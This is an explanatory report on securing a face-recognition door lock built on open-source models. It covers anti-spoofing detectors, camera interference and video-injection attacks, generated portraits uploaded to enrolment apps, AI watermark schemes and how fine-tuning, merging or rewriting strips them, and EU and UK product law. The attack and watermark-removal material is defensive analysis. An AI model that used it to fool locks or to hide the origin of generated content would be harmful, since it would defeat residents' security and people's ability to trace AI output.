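Two smaller Python libraries also make anti-spoofing optional. FaceEngine describes it as opt-in, and UniFace provides it as a separate module that the developer calls for each detected face. Both libraries, like DeepFace, use a small network design called MiniFASNet. All three probably also share its published weights, in which case an artefact that fools one library's detector may well fool the others'. DeepFace's version examines images of only 80 by 80 pixels, which retain little of the fine texture that distinguishes skin from paper.

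There is at least one exception. InsightFace's *Face Analysis Services & Licensing for Enterprise* advertises InspireFace, a development kit for phones and embedded devices, as having built-in anti-spoofing and liveness detection. These features would suit a lock, though they may not be on by default.

Pretrained face-recognition models normally come without presentation attack detection (PAD). The five public systems in Nguyen and colleagues' master-face experiments had none, and Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) note in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* that PAD usually consists of separate models. The open face-recognition libraries considered here more often include a detector that is switched off than omit one, but they are too few to show how common either arrangement is.

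DeepFace's README and InsightFace's guide give no APCER or BPCER for their detectors. InsightFace sets the liveness threshold at 0.8 and advises developers to validate it on representative inputs. Besides turning on the detector, the lock firm would therefore have to measure for itself the error rates that the earlier calculation put at 5%.

### Interference with the camera and injected video

PAD examines what is in front of the camera, so it offers little protection against someone who tampers with the camera or its signal.

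In July 2026, Fitzsimmons and Czajka showed that radio equipment can disturb a phone's camera without anyone opening the phone. They held a copper loop 9 centimetres wide against or within 3 centimetres of a Samsung A26 and fed the loop a signal of about 11.5 megahertz, which produced coloured vertical lines in the camera's pictures. They estimate that cheap versions of the equipment would cost about $400. They tested seven face matchers on videos of 50 people, again shown on a laptop screen.

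The interference mainly caused matchers to fail to recognise people. At a threshold of one false match in 1,000, the false-rejection rate of the commercial system VeriLook rose from 0% to 22%. For DINOv3, a general vision network used as a matcher, it rose from under 1% to 100%. Three other models got worse by only two or three percentage points on average. InsightFace's buffalo_l and antelopev2 had no false rejections with or without the interference.

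That last result may not hold for a lock. Fitzsimmons and Czajka compared frames from the same video with one another, so both pictures in each comparison contained the lines. A lock compares a disturbed picture with an embedding from an undisturbed enrolment photo, which could be harder to match. The researchers also recommend models trained with ArcFace's method as the best defence, but GhostFaceNet, one of the models that got worse, uses that method too. They suspect that GhostFaceNet is too small.

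Interference of this kind would mostly lock residents out. Some models did match disturbed faces to the wrong person, and VGG-Face did so for 14% of identities at the strict threshold. But the attacker could not choose which person he was matched to, so an intruder at a family's front door would be unlikely to match someone who lives there.

An attacker who can reach the cable or software between the camera and the matcher can attack more directly, by injecting a recording of a resident in place of the live video. The recording shows a real person's skin and blinking, with no paper or screen for a texture detector to find. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues class attacks behind the sensor as a matter for conventional cybersecurity, such as protecting communication channels and equipment. For the lock, this could mean putting the camera and processor in one sealed case, or having the camera sign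 its images cryptographically.

A random challenge would defeat a simple recording but might not defeat a face swap that follows the attacker's own movements. InsightFace already sells such software for legitimate purposes, including a product that changes a streamer's face in real time on a local graphics processor. The lock's enrolment app is even easier to attack. If it accepts an uploaded picture file, the attacker doesn't have to bypass a camera.

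## Generative models without reliable watermarks

An intruder could upload a generated portrait of a resident to the lock's enrolment app. Some image generators hide a content watermark in their images, a machine-readable signal that shows the content came from a model. The app could reject the portrait if it had such a watermark and the firm had the matching detector. A missing watermark would be much weaker evidence that the portrait was a real photo, because many generators don't add one.

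Suppose, for illustration, that half of the pictures in a suspicious batch are generated, and that 40% of the generated ones carry a watermark that the detector always finds. A picture without a watermark still has a 37.5% chance of being generated. An intruder who knows about the check will choose a generator that adds no watermark, so watermarks don't stop this kind of attack. They mainly help to identify content from people who didn't try to hide its origin.

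### What each kind of mark can establish

| Mark | Question it answers | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Content watermark | Did a model generate this? | In the words, pixels or sound |
| Signed metadata | Where did this file come from? | In a note attached to the file |
| Model watermark | Is this a copy of my model? | In the model's weights or behaviour |

A generator signs metadata by writing a short note into the image file and adding a digital signature that covers both the note and the picture. The signature check fails if anyone has changed a pixel or a word of the note. The usual standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that wrote it. However, the note is easy to lose, because social media platforms often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*).

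*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) uses a backdoor to watermark a model. The owner picks, say, 100 abstract pictures, gives each a random label, and trains the network to return those labels while it also learns its real task. The owner can then test a suspected copy on the same pictures. An unrelated network with ten possible labels would match about 10 of the 100 by chance, so a network that matches 90 is almost certainly a copy. The watermark could help the owner in a licensing dispute, but it doesn't prevent copying or show whether a particular picture or text came from the model.

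Watermarking terms vary. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) uses "model watermarking" for watermarks that a system adds to content while the model is generating it.

### A text watermark from a secret word list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that makes a model slightly prefer certain words. It works on tokens, but whole words are easier to follow:

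1. Before the model chooses a word, the program combines the previous word with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a favoured half and an ordinary half. The split changes from word to word.
2. The program adds a small bonus to the model's score for every favoured word.
3. The model chooses as usual. If several words would do, the bonus makes a favoured one more likely. If only one word makes sense, the bonus is too small to matter.
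4. To check a text, a detector with the key repeats the split at every word and counts how many words were favoured.

The detector doesn't need the model. In a text of 200 words that nobody has marked, about 100 words should be favoured by chance. If the detector finds 130, it computes

z = (130 − 0.5 · 200) / √(200 · 0.5 · 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

This score is how many standard deviations the count is above the number expected by chance. If the words behave like independent coin tosses, fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score this high. Repeated phrases break that assumption, so a well-designed detector counts each distinct pair of neighbouring words only once.

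Short texts give much weaker evidence. A 50-word text with 33 favoured words, a similar share, has a z-score of about 2.3, and roughly one unmarked text in 60 would score at least as high. A teacher who used that score as the cutoff would wrongly accuse about five of 300 honest students.

Other schemes avoid favouring any words. Anthropic uses a version of one, Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A random number normally settles such choices. With the watermark, the key and the few preceding words settle them, so each word is still about as common as before. The detector checks whether the choices match those the key would produce. Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini model and found no significant difference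 in their ratings.

The watermark depends on places where the model has a real choice of words. Anthropic notes that it is sparse in factual passages and computer code, and that a proofread text may contain too few of the model's own words for detection. A complete rewrite removes it. Even a clear detection shows only that the model was probably involved, because the detector can't distinguish text the model wrote from text it heavily edited.

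### An image watermark trained into the decoder

Many image generators first compose a compressed version of a picture, and a separate network, the decoder, turns it into pixels. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, changed the decoder so that it marks every picture it produces:

1. They trained two networks together, one that hides a string of 48 bits in a picture and one that reads it back. During training they cropped, compressed and otherwise damaged the pictures, so the reader learned to cope with such changes.
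2. They discarded the first network and kept the reader.
3. They chose a fixed 48-bit signature for the copy of the generator they wanted to mark.
4. They fine-tuned the decoder until the reader found that signature in its pictures, while penalising visible differences from the original decoder's output.
5. To check a picture, the owner runs the reader and counts the bits that match the signature.

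An unmarked picture should match about 24 of the 48 bits. If the owner treats a picture as marked only when at least 41 bits match, about one unmarked picture in three million would trigger a false alarm. Fernandez and colleagues report that their detector recognised more than 90% of generated pictures after cropping removed nine tenths of the image, with a false-alarm rate below one in a million.

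Anyone who downloads this generator gets watermarked images without running extra code. But the watermark is only in the decoder, so it depends on users not changing it. *Stable Signature is Unstable* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that further training of the decoder could remove the watermark with little loss of image quality.

### Marks that depend on an extra step

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watermark everything the model produces, because users don't control the watermarking code. Once a publisher releases the weights, each adopter chooses the program that runs them. If a separate step adds the watermark, it will appear only when the adopter keeps that step, and some adopters will leave it out without knowing it existed.

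Hugging Face's Diffusers library watermarks pictures from Stable Diffusion XL by default, but only if the developer has installed a separate watermarking package. Otherwise it produces unmarked pictures without an error message. Its pipelines for earlier Stable Diffusion models add no watermark.

SynthID Text has been part of the Transformers library since late 2024, but it is off until the developer supplies a set of secret keys. If the library came with one key for everybody, anyone could read it and use it to watermark text that a person had written.

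Open voice-cloning tools vary more in whether they watermark their output. Resemble AI's Chatterbox puts an inaudible watermark in every recording it generates, and MyShell's OpenVoice does so by default. Coqui's XTTS, an older and popular model, comes without one. Chatterbox and OpenVoice add the watermark with separate code that runs after the model has generated the speech, so a developer who writes a different program around the same weights can lose it.

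Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators, chosen mostly from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, to see how many mark their images. They generated at least two images with each one and looked for marks in the images, documentation and any available code. Nineteen systems (38%) used some machine-readable mark.

| Where the system gets its model | Systems tested | Systems with a mark |
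|---|---|---|
| The company's own model | 10 | 8 |
| Another company's model, reached over the internet | 15 | 6 |
| Open models, run from their Hugging Face pages | 5 | 0 |
| Image apps on Hugging Face Spaces | 5 | 2 |
| Other companies' models under the system's own brand | 15 | 3 |

The figure of 38% overstates how widely pictures are marked. Five of the 19 systems marked only some of their pictures. Twelve used metadata and only eight used an invisible watermark, including one that used both. Nine systems added visible labels, but five of those let users remove them, for instance by paying for a subscription.

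The low counts for open models are consistent with watermarks being lost between a model's publication and its use in a product. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs both use an open-source watermarking library with some of their models, yet Rijsbosch and colleagues could not find its watermark in many of the systems built on those models. The open models they ran from Hugging Face pages included Stability AI's Stable Diffusion XL and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1-dev, and neither produced a watermarked image.

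Some of the 31 systems without a detected watermark may have had one. The researchers could test only for watermarks with a public detector, and some companies, such as Meta, keep their detectors private. The audit took place more than a year before marking became compulsory in the European Union, so the share of large commercial services that watermark their output is probably higher now.

### Marks in the weights

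To make an open model watermark its output regardless of which program runs it, a publisher has to build the watermark into the weights. For text, one approach is to train the model on text marked by a watermarking program until the model learns that program's word preferences. Another method, GaussMark, adds small random numbers to some of the weights. The owner keeps a record of the numbers and can later test whether a text shows their influence.

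Adopters then change the weights for ordinary reasons. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) surveyed research and popular models on Hugging Face and identified four main kinds of change that a durable watermark has to survive: quantization (which rounds the weights), pruning, merging and fine-tuning. Publishers need a watermark small enough to leave the model's writing unharmed but large enough to survive these changes.

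*OpenStamp* (2026) tested how well watermarks in the weights of Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, survive fine-tuning. The researchers continued training the watermarked models on ordinary web text and measured detection every 500 steps, with each detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. All the watermarks became harder to detect, but OpenStamp, the researchers' own method, held up better than GaussMark, Unremovable, and a trained-in version of the word-list scheme.

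The whole test used about 60 million tokens, roughly 0.003% of the two trillion Meta used to train Llama 2. This is a modest amount of retraining for an adopter with a large document collection. A 1% false-alarm rate is convenient for comparing methods but too high for accusing anyone, and a stricter setting would detect fewer marked texts.

*OpenStamp* notes that after instruction fine-tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, a watermark can remain strong in general text but weaken in the model's answers to instructions. A publisher who tested only general text would miss the weakening in answers, which are what most people use a chatbot to produce.

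Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them, into one model with the skills of each. It takes little compute and is popular. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) counts more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face and describes merging as surprisingly harmful to watermarks in the weights.

Merging models could weaken a watermark that consists of a pattern added to the weights. If someone averages the marked model with a related unmarked one, the merged model contains the pattern at half strength. If the detection signal also halves, a 200-word text that would have had a z-score of 4.2 has only 2.1. Because the z-score grows with the square root of a text's length, it takes 800 words to reach 4.2 again, and 3,200 after a second merge of the same kind. Real networks don't respond this evenly, but someone could weaken a watermark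 this way without knowing that either model had one.

Earlier tests merged a watermarked model only with its own unwatermarked original. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* used several fine-tuned models, repeated merging and three merging algorithms. It also proposes a more durable watermark. The experiments suggest that the earlier, simpler test approximates the worst case well, so publishers can check durability against merging without trying every combination. Durability against fine-tuning is a separate property, though, and an adopter may well both merge and fine-tune the model.

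### What theory rules out

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue that strong content watermarks, which nobody can erase without making the content noticeably worse, are impossible. Their proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether a piece of content is still good. It also assumes that the attacker can make random changes that often keep the content good and that, repeated enough times, could lead to almost any other good answer.

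The researchers argue that a usable detector must rarely flag unmarked content, so most good answers to a request must count as unmarked. An attacker who keeps changing a marked answer, and rejects changes that lower its quality, eventually reaches what amounts to a random choice among the good answers, which is very probably unmarked. The attacker needs neither the secret key nor the model's weights. The researchers tried this on three published text watermarks and removed all of them with only minor loss of quality.

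The proof's assumptions are debatable. Quality is easy to judge in a short essay but harder in a long technical report, where a small change may introduce an error that the attacker doesn't notice. Making enough changes may also take more work than writing the text by hand. But language models are getting better at judging and rewriting text, so both assumptions are becoming more realistic. The proof also doesn't rule out weaker watermarks that work when people paste in a model's answer unchanged.

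Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) reached a more hopeful result for open models in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*. Their method adds a watermark by slightly altering the weights of the model's last layer, and the owner can detect it from the text alone. They prove that an attacker who has the weights can't remove the watermark without damaging the model, provided the attacker's knowledge is limited in certain ways. In one experiment, when they disturbed the weights enough that the detector caught only half of the marked texts, the model's quality score fell to 0 out of 100.

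The two proofs are compatible because they assume attackers with different abilities. The attacker in *Watermarks in the Sand* can recognise and produce good alternatives, while the other proof limits what the attacker knows about good text. Fine-tuning on new text supplies some of that knowledge, which may be why Unremovable, apparently the same method under another name, lost strength in the *OpenStamp* test. This limit is also hard to justify in practice while anyone can download another capable model. Someone who has an unmarked model of similar quality doesn't need to remove a watermark.

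### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, so it now applies to both. Providers do not have to go back and mark content generated before August 2.

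According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a mark must come with a means of detecting it. Together, they must be effective, reliable, robust and able to work with other providers' solutions, as far as technically feasible. Costs help determine what a provider must do, but a provider isn't excused from using a feasible solution because it lacks the resources. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the AI Act.

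The Act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules, but not from Article 50. Article 50's marking duty does not cover open-source components, such as a model or a library, that don't amount to a system alone. A publisher who uploads only the weights of an image generator therefore has no duty to mark the generator's output, but a developer who packages the same weights into a free, open-source app with a user interface does, as does a company that builds a paid website on them.

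Hugging Face can display a ready-made interface next to a model that someone else published. Rijsbosch and colleagues write that it isn't obvious who is responsible in such cases.

An adopter may rely on a watermark already in the model but remains responsible for whether the mark works. It should therefore test the watermark again after fine-tuning or merging the model. The guidelines encourage model publishers to build in marking where this is proportionate and feasible. JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, an article on the first draft of the Code of Practice, reports that the draft went further and suggested that open-weight models carry marks trained into their weights.

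The marking duty doesn't apply to the lock, because it recognises faces and doesn't generate any. If the firm added spoken instructions from an open voice model, it would have to check how the rules apply. The European Commission accepts simpler marks for products such as car navigation systems, whose output is mainly instructions and can't leave the product. The lock's voice might qualify for these simpler marks, unless the firm also sent the recordings to residents' phones.

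### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission published it in June 2026 and, with the AI Board of member states, judged it adequate on July 8 and 9, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Providers who don't sign must show by other means that their measures are good enough. Around 190 organisations had signed by July 31, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Companies that only publish models may also sign.

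For images, audio and video, the Code generally requires both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and texts under 200 tokens (about 150 words) don't need one. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, has said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts (Euractiv, cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

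Two of the Code's rules are awkward for open systems. Signed metadata depends on a private key, but a program that runs on a user's own computer would have to contain that key, and the user could extract it and sign other files. The European Commission therefore relaxes the requirement to keep the key confidential when a local program can't do so, which preserves the metadata but makes its signature much less trustworthy.

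The Code also requires providers to forbid users from deliberately stripping metadata, according to the news-industry standards body IPTC. An open-source licence lets people modify a program, normally including its marking code. A publisher of an open-source image app that signs the Code may need to forbid misuse of the output while still allowing changes to the program, and it has little means of enforcing a ban on either.

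Providers must offer a way to check for their marks, usually for free. By February 2, 2027, their watermark detectors must also work together, so that people don't have to try each one in turn. But searching with many detectors at once could multiply false alarms. If 100 detectors each wrongly flagged one human text in 10,000, a search across all of them would flag about 1% of human texts. Providers would need stricter thresholds, and would then miss more of the short or edited texts that are already hard to detect.

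Large closed services can comply more easily. Anthropic announced in August that it would watermark text from future Claude models worldwide and extend this to older models over the following months. It controls the servers, so users can't skip the watermarking step.

Providers that break the rules risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000. But because the marking duty applies to providers, it doesn't cover an intruder who runs an open image model at home without its watermarking step, generates a portrait of a resident, and uploads it to the lock's enrolment app.

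## Whether defences belong in the library or with the adopter

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, a company that supplies an image generator has to mark its output, even if it built the generator from other people's parts. People agree less about who should provide other defences, such as restricted loaders for model files and presentation attack detection (PAD). Some want maintainers to build these in and switch them on, so that a library is secure by default, meaning safe when the developer changes no settings. Others think each adopter should add what its own product needs.

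### The case for building defences in

Supporters of built-in defences usually start by claiming that most adopters keep the default settings. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it in machine learning. Many LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version, as the installer does unless a developer specifies otherwise. Nguyen and colleagues' count of unsafe loading code doesn't separate developers who kept a default from those who overrode one.

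Developers also disable default defences that get in their way. The lock firm, for example, would probably switch off a detector that kept rejecting residents.

Another argument is that maintainers can do the work once for everybody. Suppose 1,000 firms each need 10 hours to add a photo detector to their product and 30 hours to test it with their own camera, which makes 40,000 hours in total. If the library's maintainers add the detector, they save the firms about 10,000 hours, because each firm still has to do its own testing. A restricted loader needs hardly any local testing, so building it in saves nearly all the work. (The hours are invented, but the difference between the two defences is real.)

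Central fixes also have to exist and reach users. Digregorio and colleagues cite a study of the software supply chain for large language models in which only 56% of vulnerabilities had a fix available. They also argue that slow upgrading is self-reinforcing. Because many users stay on old versions and file formats, maintainers have to keep supporting those formats, which leaves a way around the new protections.

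The claim that adopters lack expertise has somewhat better support. In the survey by Digregorio and colleagues, few people from outside cybersecurity still worried about code execution once Keras's safe mode was on. Most respondents worked in machine learning, so a firm that mainly makes door hardware may well know less than they do. But the survey was about loading files, so it doesn't show whether such a firm could choose and test a photo detector.

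### The case for leaving them to the adopter

A library's maintainers don't know which camera an adopter will use, who might attack the product or how many false rejections its users will tolerate. This is a serious objection to building PAD into a library, since a detector that works with one camera may do little better than guessing with another. It is a much weaker objection to a restricted loader. Maintainers can stop a face model from running a stranger's commands when it loads without knowing where it will be used, because running them is a bad idea whether the model is in a lock, a bank or a laboratory.

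The work seems best divided by whether a defence's right setting depends on the product. Library maintainers should switch on by default any defence whose right setting is the same nearly everywhere. For the others, they can supply the parts, but somebody who knows the product has to choose the threshold and test the result.

Opponents also point out that anyone can edit open code and remove a defence. How much this matters depends on whom the defence protects. PAD protects the lock's owner from an intruder, who can't edit the software inside the lock. The firm can edit it, but has no reason to remove a defence from its own product. A content watermark is meant to help other people identify what a user has generated, and that user may want to remove it. The objection is therefore strong against relying on watermarks in open generators, but weak against PAD or safe loading.

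A weak defence may also create false confidence, as the ratings for Keras's safe mode suggest. Safety labels can too, as when Hugging Face marked the Skops exploits "Safe" even though none of its scanners supported that format.

False confidence makes a defence worse than useless only if people take on more extra risk than the defence removes. Suppose it misses a share m of attacks, and users who trust it expose themselves to k times as many. They end up worse off if

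k · m > 1

A defence that misses 5% of attacks would leave users worse off only if it made them more than 20 times as exposed. For a detector that misses 32%, the threshold is slightly more than three times. The survey measured users' comfort, not their behaviour, so it can't be used to estimate k, the factor by which exposure rises. Still, the formula suggests that a poor detector with a reassuring name is dangerous, while a good loader with known gaps is usually worth having.

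The last objection is that volunteers can't take on product liability. An unpaid programmer who gives away a face-recognition library can't pay for every resulting burglary, and might stop publishing if she had to. This is a good argument against making her liable, but she can choose safer defaults without guaranteeing anyone's product, so it is still reasonable to ask her to.

### A bank, a switched-off detector and a fork

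If a doctoral student publishes a face-recognition library for experiments and a bank uses it to check customers' selfies, the bank should supply the defences that its use requires. The bank has fraud records and security staff, and its money is at stake, while the student may not know that the bank uses the library. It would be odd if her duties grew each time an adopter with stricter security needs downloaded her code.

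Some defaults in the library can still be harmful. If a restricted loader is on by default, a researcher who needs an unusual file gets an error message and can change the setting in a minute. If it is off by default, a bank gets no message that it is unprotected and may not discover the problem until an attack.

PAD is different even here. A researcher measuring how well a model recognises faces could get misleading results if a detector silently removed some genuine pictures before the test. People also use face libraries to sort family albums, and they want the software to recognise faces in scanned prints.

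DeepFace ships with its anti-spoofing option switched off, which is defensible in a library with so many uses. Its maintainers have provided the part that a small firm would find hardest to build. The same default would be hard to defend in a package sold for door locks, because every buyer has to guard against people who hold up a photo to fool the lock. A general library can also do harm if its documentation presents a face match as proof of identity without mentioning the anti-spoofing option.

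Suppose the maintainers do switch PAD on, but somebody publishes a fork, a modified copy of the project, with the detector removed to make it faster. The lock firm picks the fork because it runs well on a cheap processor. The lock still opens for a photo, even though the original maintainers did everything that supporters of built-in defences ask. The person who made the fork should have announced the change prominently, but only the firm could test the finished lock with a photo. Built-in defences therefore reduce the number of careless products, but an adopter still can't safely skip its own test.

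### Why maintainers leave defences out

Compatibility is the best-documented reason. PyTorch's restricted loader, for instance, rejects some harmless files. Digregorio and colleagues give another example from XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees. Its normal format stores no executable code but omits some settings needed to resume training. The documentation recommends pickle for people who train a model together because it keeps those settings, although pickle files can execute code when loaded.

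Of the five model hubs that Digregorio and colleagues examined, only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploaded models. Kaggle, a data-science site owned by Google, relied mainly on running code in isolated online notebooks, which doesn't protect someone who downloads the file. The comparison doesn't show why the other four hubs documented no scanning.

Lack of time and money is a likely cause. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays open-source maintainers, 60% of maintainers said they were unpaid. The survey covered open-source software in general. The largest deep-learning frameworks have corporate backing, so the figure probably fits small face-recognition libraries better than it fits PyTorch.

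Academic incentives may also matter, since a researcher can publish a more accurate face model without adding any protection for products. Of the six servers in Oligo Security's account of copied code, the only one with no fix at all was a research project. This is slight evidence, and a single case can't show how much incentives contribute.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks authors in its paper checklist whether their paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models and image generators. Its guidelines suggest usage rules, restricted access and safety filters. NeurIPS acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult and asks for a good-faith effort, but authors can answer "no" or "not applicable". The question concerns harm that users might do with a model, so an author could answer it fully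 and still release a face matcher that accepts a photo in place of a live face.

For PAD, training data is another obstacle. The distributors of several standard datasets, including Replay-Attack, allow only research use. A maintainer who wants companies to use a detector may have to collect new recordings of faces, prints and screens, with the consent of everyone filmed. Lawyers disagree about whether the restriction covers weights trained on the data, so a cautious maintainer may leave the weights out of the library.

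Some maintainers state in writing that they do not promise protection. PyTorch's security policy treats an untrusted model as untrusted code, and TensorFlow's developers describe their SavedModel format as insecure for models from untrusted sources. Researchers can use such a policy to see which flaws the maintainers will accept as vulnerabilities, and adopters can see what they have to handle themselves. PyTorch and TensorFlow are two of the largest projects, and smaller repositories may have no policy.

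No survey seems to have asked the maintainers of face-recognition libraries why they leave PAD out or switched off. Money, incentives and data licences are plausible reasons, but nobody yet knows how much each contributes.

### How the Cyber Resilience Act divides the duty

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It places most of the obligations on the manufacturer, meaning whoever markets a product under their own name. The lock firm counts as a manufacturer even though it wrote little of the software.

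| Role | Example | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor to someone else's open project | A programmer who corrects a bug in a face library | None | None |
| Publisher who earns nothing from open software | A student who releases a face library | None | None |
| Open-source software steward | A foundation that keeps a widely used framework going | A written security policy, cooperation with authorities, some reporting | None |
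| Manufacturer | The lock firm | A secure product, checks on components, updates, reporting | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Commercial activity separates a manufacturer from the student. It includes charging for the software, charging more than cost for technical support, and accepting donations that exceed costs with the intention of making a profit. Receiving money from a company that uses the software isn't enough. Hosting other people's software on an open platform doesn't count as supplying it, which helps model hubs.

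A steward has to be an organisation, so a lone volunteer can't be one. According to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the role is new and people are still asking what it means in practice. The European Commission calls the rules for stewards "light-touch".

It is less certain how the Act applies to downloadable weights. The Act defines free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared, but it isn't obvious what counts as a face model's source code when the publisher keeps the training data private. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the Commission's July 2026 guidance adopted a broader definition that an industry coalition had requested. Under either definition, the Act would probably not cover a publisher who gives weights away with no commercial purpose.

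The lock firm does not have that option. According to the law firm CMS, smart door locks are class I "important" products under the Act and must go through a stricter assessment than, say, a connected coffee machine. Selling the face reader without the bolt probably wouldn't help, because biometric readers fall under a different "important" category, identity management systems, according to another law firm, HSF Kramer.

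The European Union requires products to have a secure default configuration and to protect against unauthorised access, as far as the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that these requirements apply. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. If a lock opens for a printed photo because its face library lacks a defence against this, the lock very probably has a vulnerability. The library itself probably doesn't, because the library doesn't decide who may enter.

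The firm must also take due care that other people's components don't compromise the lock, including free ones that the Act doesn't cover. The Act suggests checking for the CE mark that shows conformity, looking at a component's history of security updates, searching vulnerability databases and running additional tests. These checks suit a library better than a downloaded model. A free model will seldom carry the mark, its publisher may never update it, and a database of software flaws won't list an undiscovered backdoor. The firm therefore has to rely mostly on testing to check the face model.

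If the firm finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the maintainer, fix the problem in its own product, and share any fix it writes. Some of the adopters' work therefore goes back to the library. These duties may not cover a photo detector that the firm trains for its own lock, since the missing detector arguably isn't a flaw in the library. The Act also allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestations for open-source software, and companies that use the software could pay for them.

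The Act covers only some forks. Anyone who substantially modifies a product already on the market, and then supplies it commercially, takes on a manufacturer's duties for the affected part, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall security. Someone who turns a non-commercial library into a commercial one under their own name is a manufacturer. A hobbyist who removes the detector and gives the fork away has no duties under the Act, so the lock firm remains responsible for noticing that the detector is missing.

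Most of these rules apply from December 11, 2027. Locks sold before then are exempt from them unless the firm later modifies those locks substantially. The reporting duties have applied since September 11, 2026, and they also cover products already sold, as Jones Day (2026) points out. When the firm learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its lock, it has 24 hours to send the authorities a first warning and 72 hours to send details. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Small firms don't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

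The European Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is more than 80 pages long and is not binding. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the guidance confirms the general exemption for freely available software that nobody markets commercially.

A separate EU directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from unsafe products even if they weren't at fault, and a lack of security updates can make a product unsafe. The directive covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product, an injured person can claim against the company but not against the volunteer who wrote the software.

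### The AI Act's rules for components and biometrics

The AI Act also generally exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to the transparency duties in Article 50. Companies that supply parts for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access the provider needs. Publishers of free and open-source components are exempt from this duty, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The publisher of an open-source face matcher is therefore exempt, because a face matcher isn't general-purpose.

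Providers of high-risk systems have to protect them against threats such as poisoned training data, tampered models and adversarial examples. A provider that uses an open model therefore has to deal with its weaknesses without any right to the publisher's help. This may push providers towards paid models that come with a contract.

High-risk systems include those for remote biometric identification, which identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, such as a camera that picks out known faces in a crowd. The lock probably doesn't count, because residents present themselves to it, and the Act's introduction excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm someone's identity for access to a device or premises. The firm would have to reconsider this if it added a feature that recognised everyone who walked past the house.

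The AI Act's high-risk rules for such systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, and FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists biometrics among the uses whose deadline moved to December 2, 2027. The new deadline is nine days before most of the Cyber Resilience Act takes effect. A product covered by both laws can meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's, provided its declaration of conformity demonstrates the required level of protection.

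### The United Kingdom's narrower rules

The United Kingdom also puts the duty on those who sell connected products, but requires much less of them. Since April 29, 2024, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has required manufacturers of consumer devices to avoid universal default passwords, publish a contact for reporting security problems and state how long they will provide security updates. These rules contain no general requirement to check open-source components or make products secure by default.

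The lock firm could meet all three requirements by giving each lock its own password, publishing an email address and promising updates until 2031, even if the lock opened for a photo of a resident. The firm could sell the lock without ever testing it with such a photo, though a buyer might still have a claim under ordinary consumer law.

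## What maintainers can ship and what adopters can check

In about a week, the lock firm could do much more for its customers than British law requires. Some protections must come from the publishers of the libraries and models it uses, because only they know which files they meant to release. Researchers have measured the overhead of several of these protections, but rarely how many attacks they prevent, so much of the advice is based on judgement.

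### Signing a model

An adopter who downloads an unsigned model has to trust that the hub delivered what the publisher uploaded. A digital signature lets the adopter check. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, present a signing tool for models that uses Sigstore, a service for signing software. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has since published a standard format for such signatures, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. A publisher and an adopter would use them like this:

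1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the release. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The program writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
3. The publisher logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or Microsoft. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a newly made signing key. The certificate typically expires within minutes.
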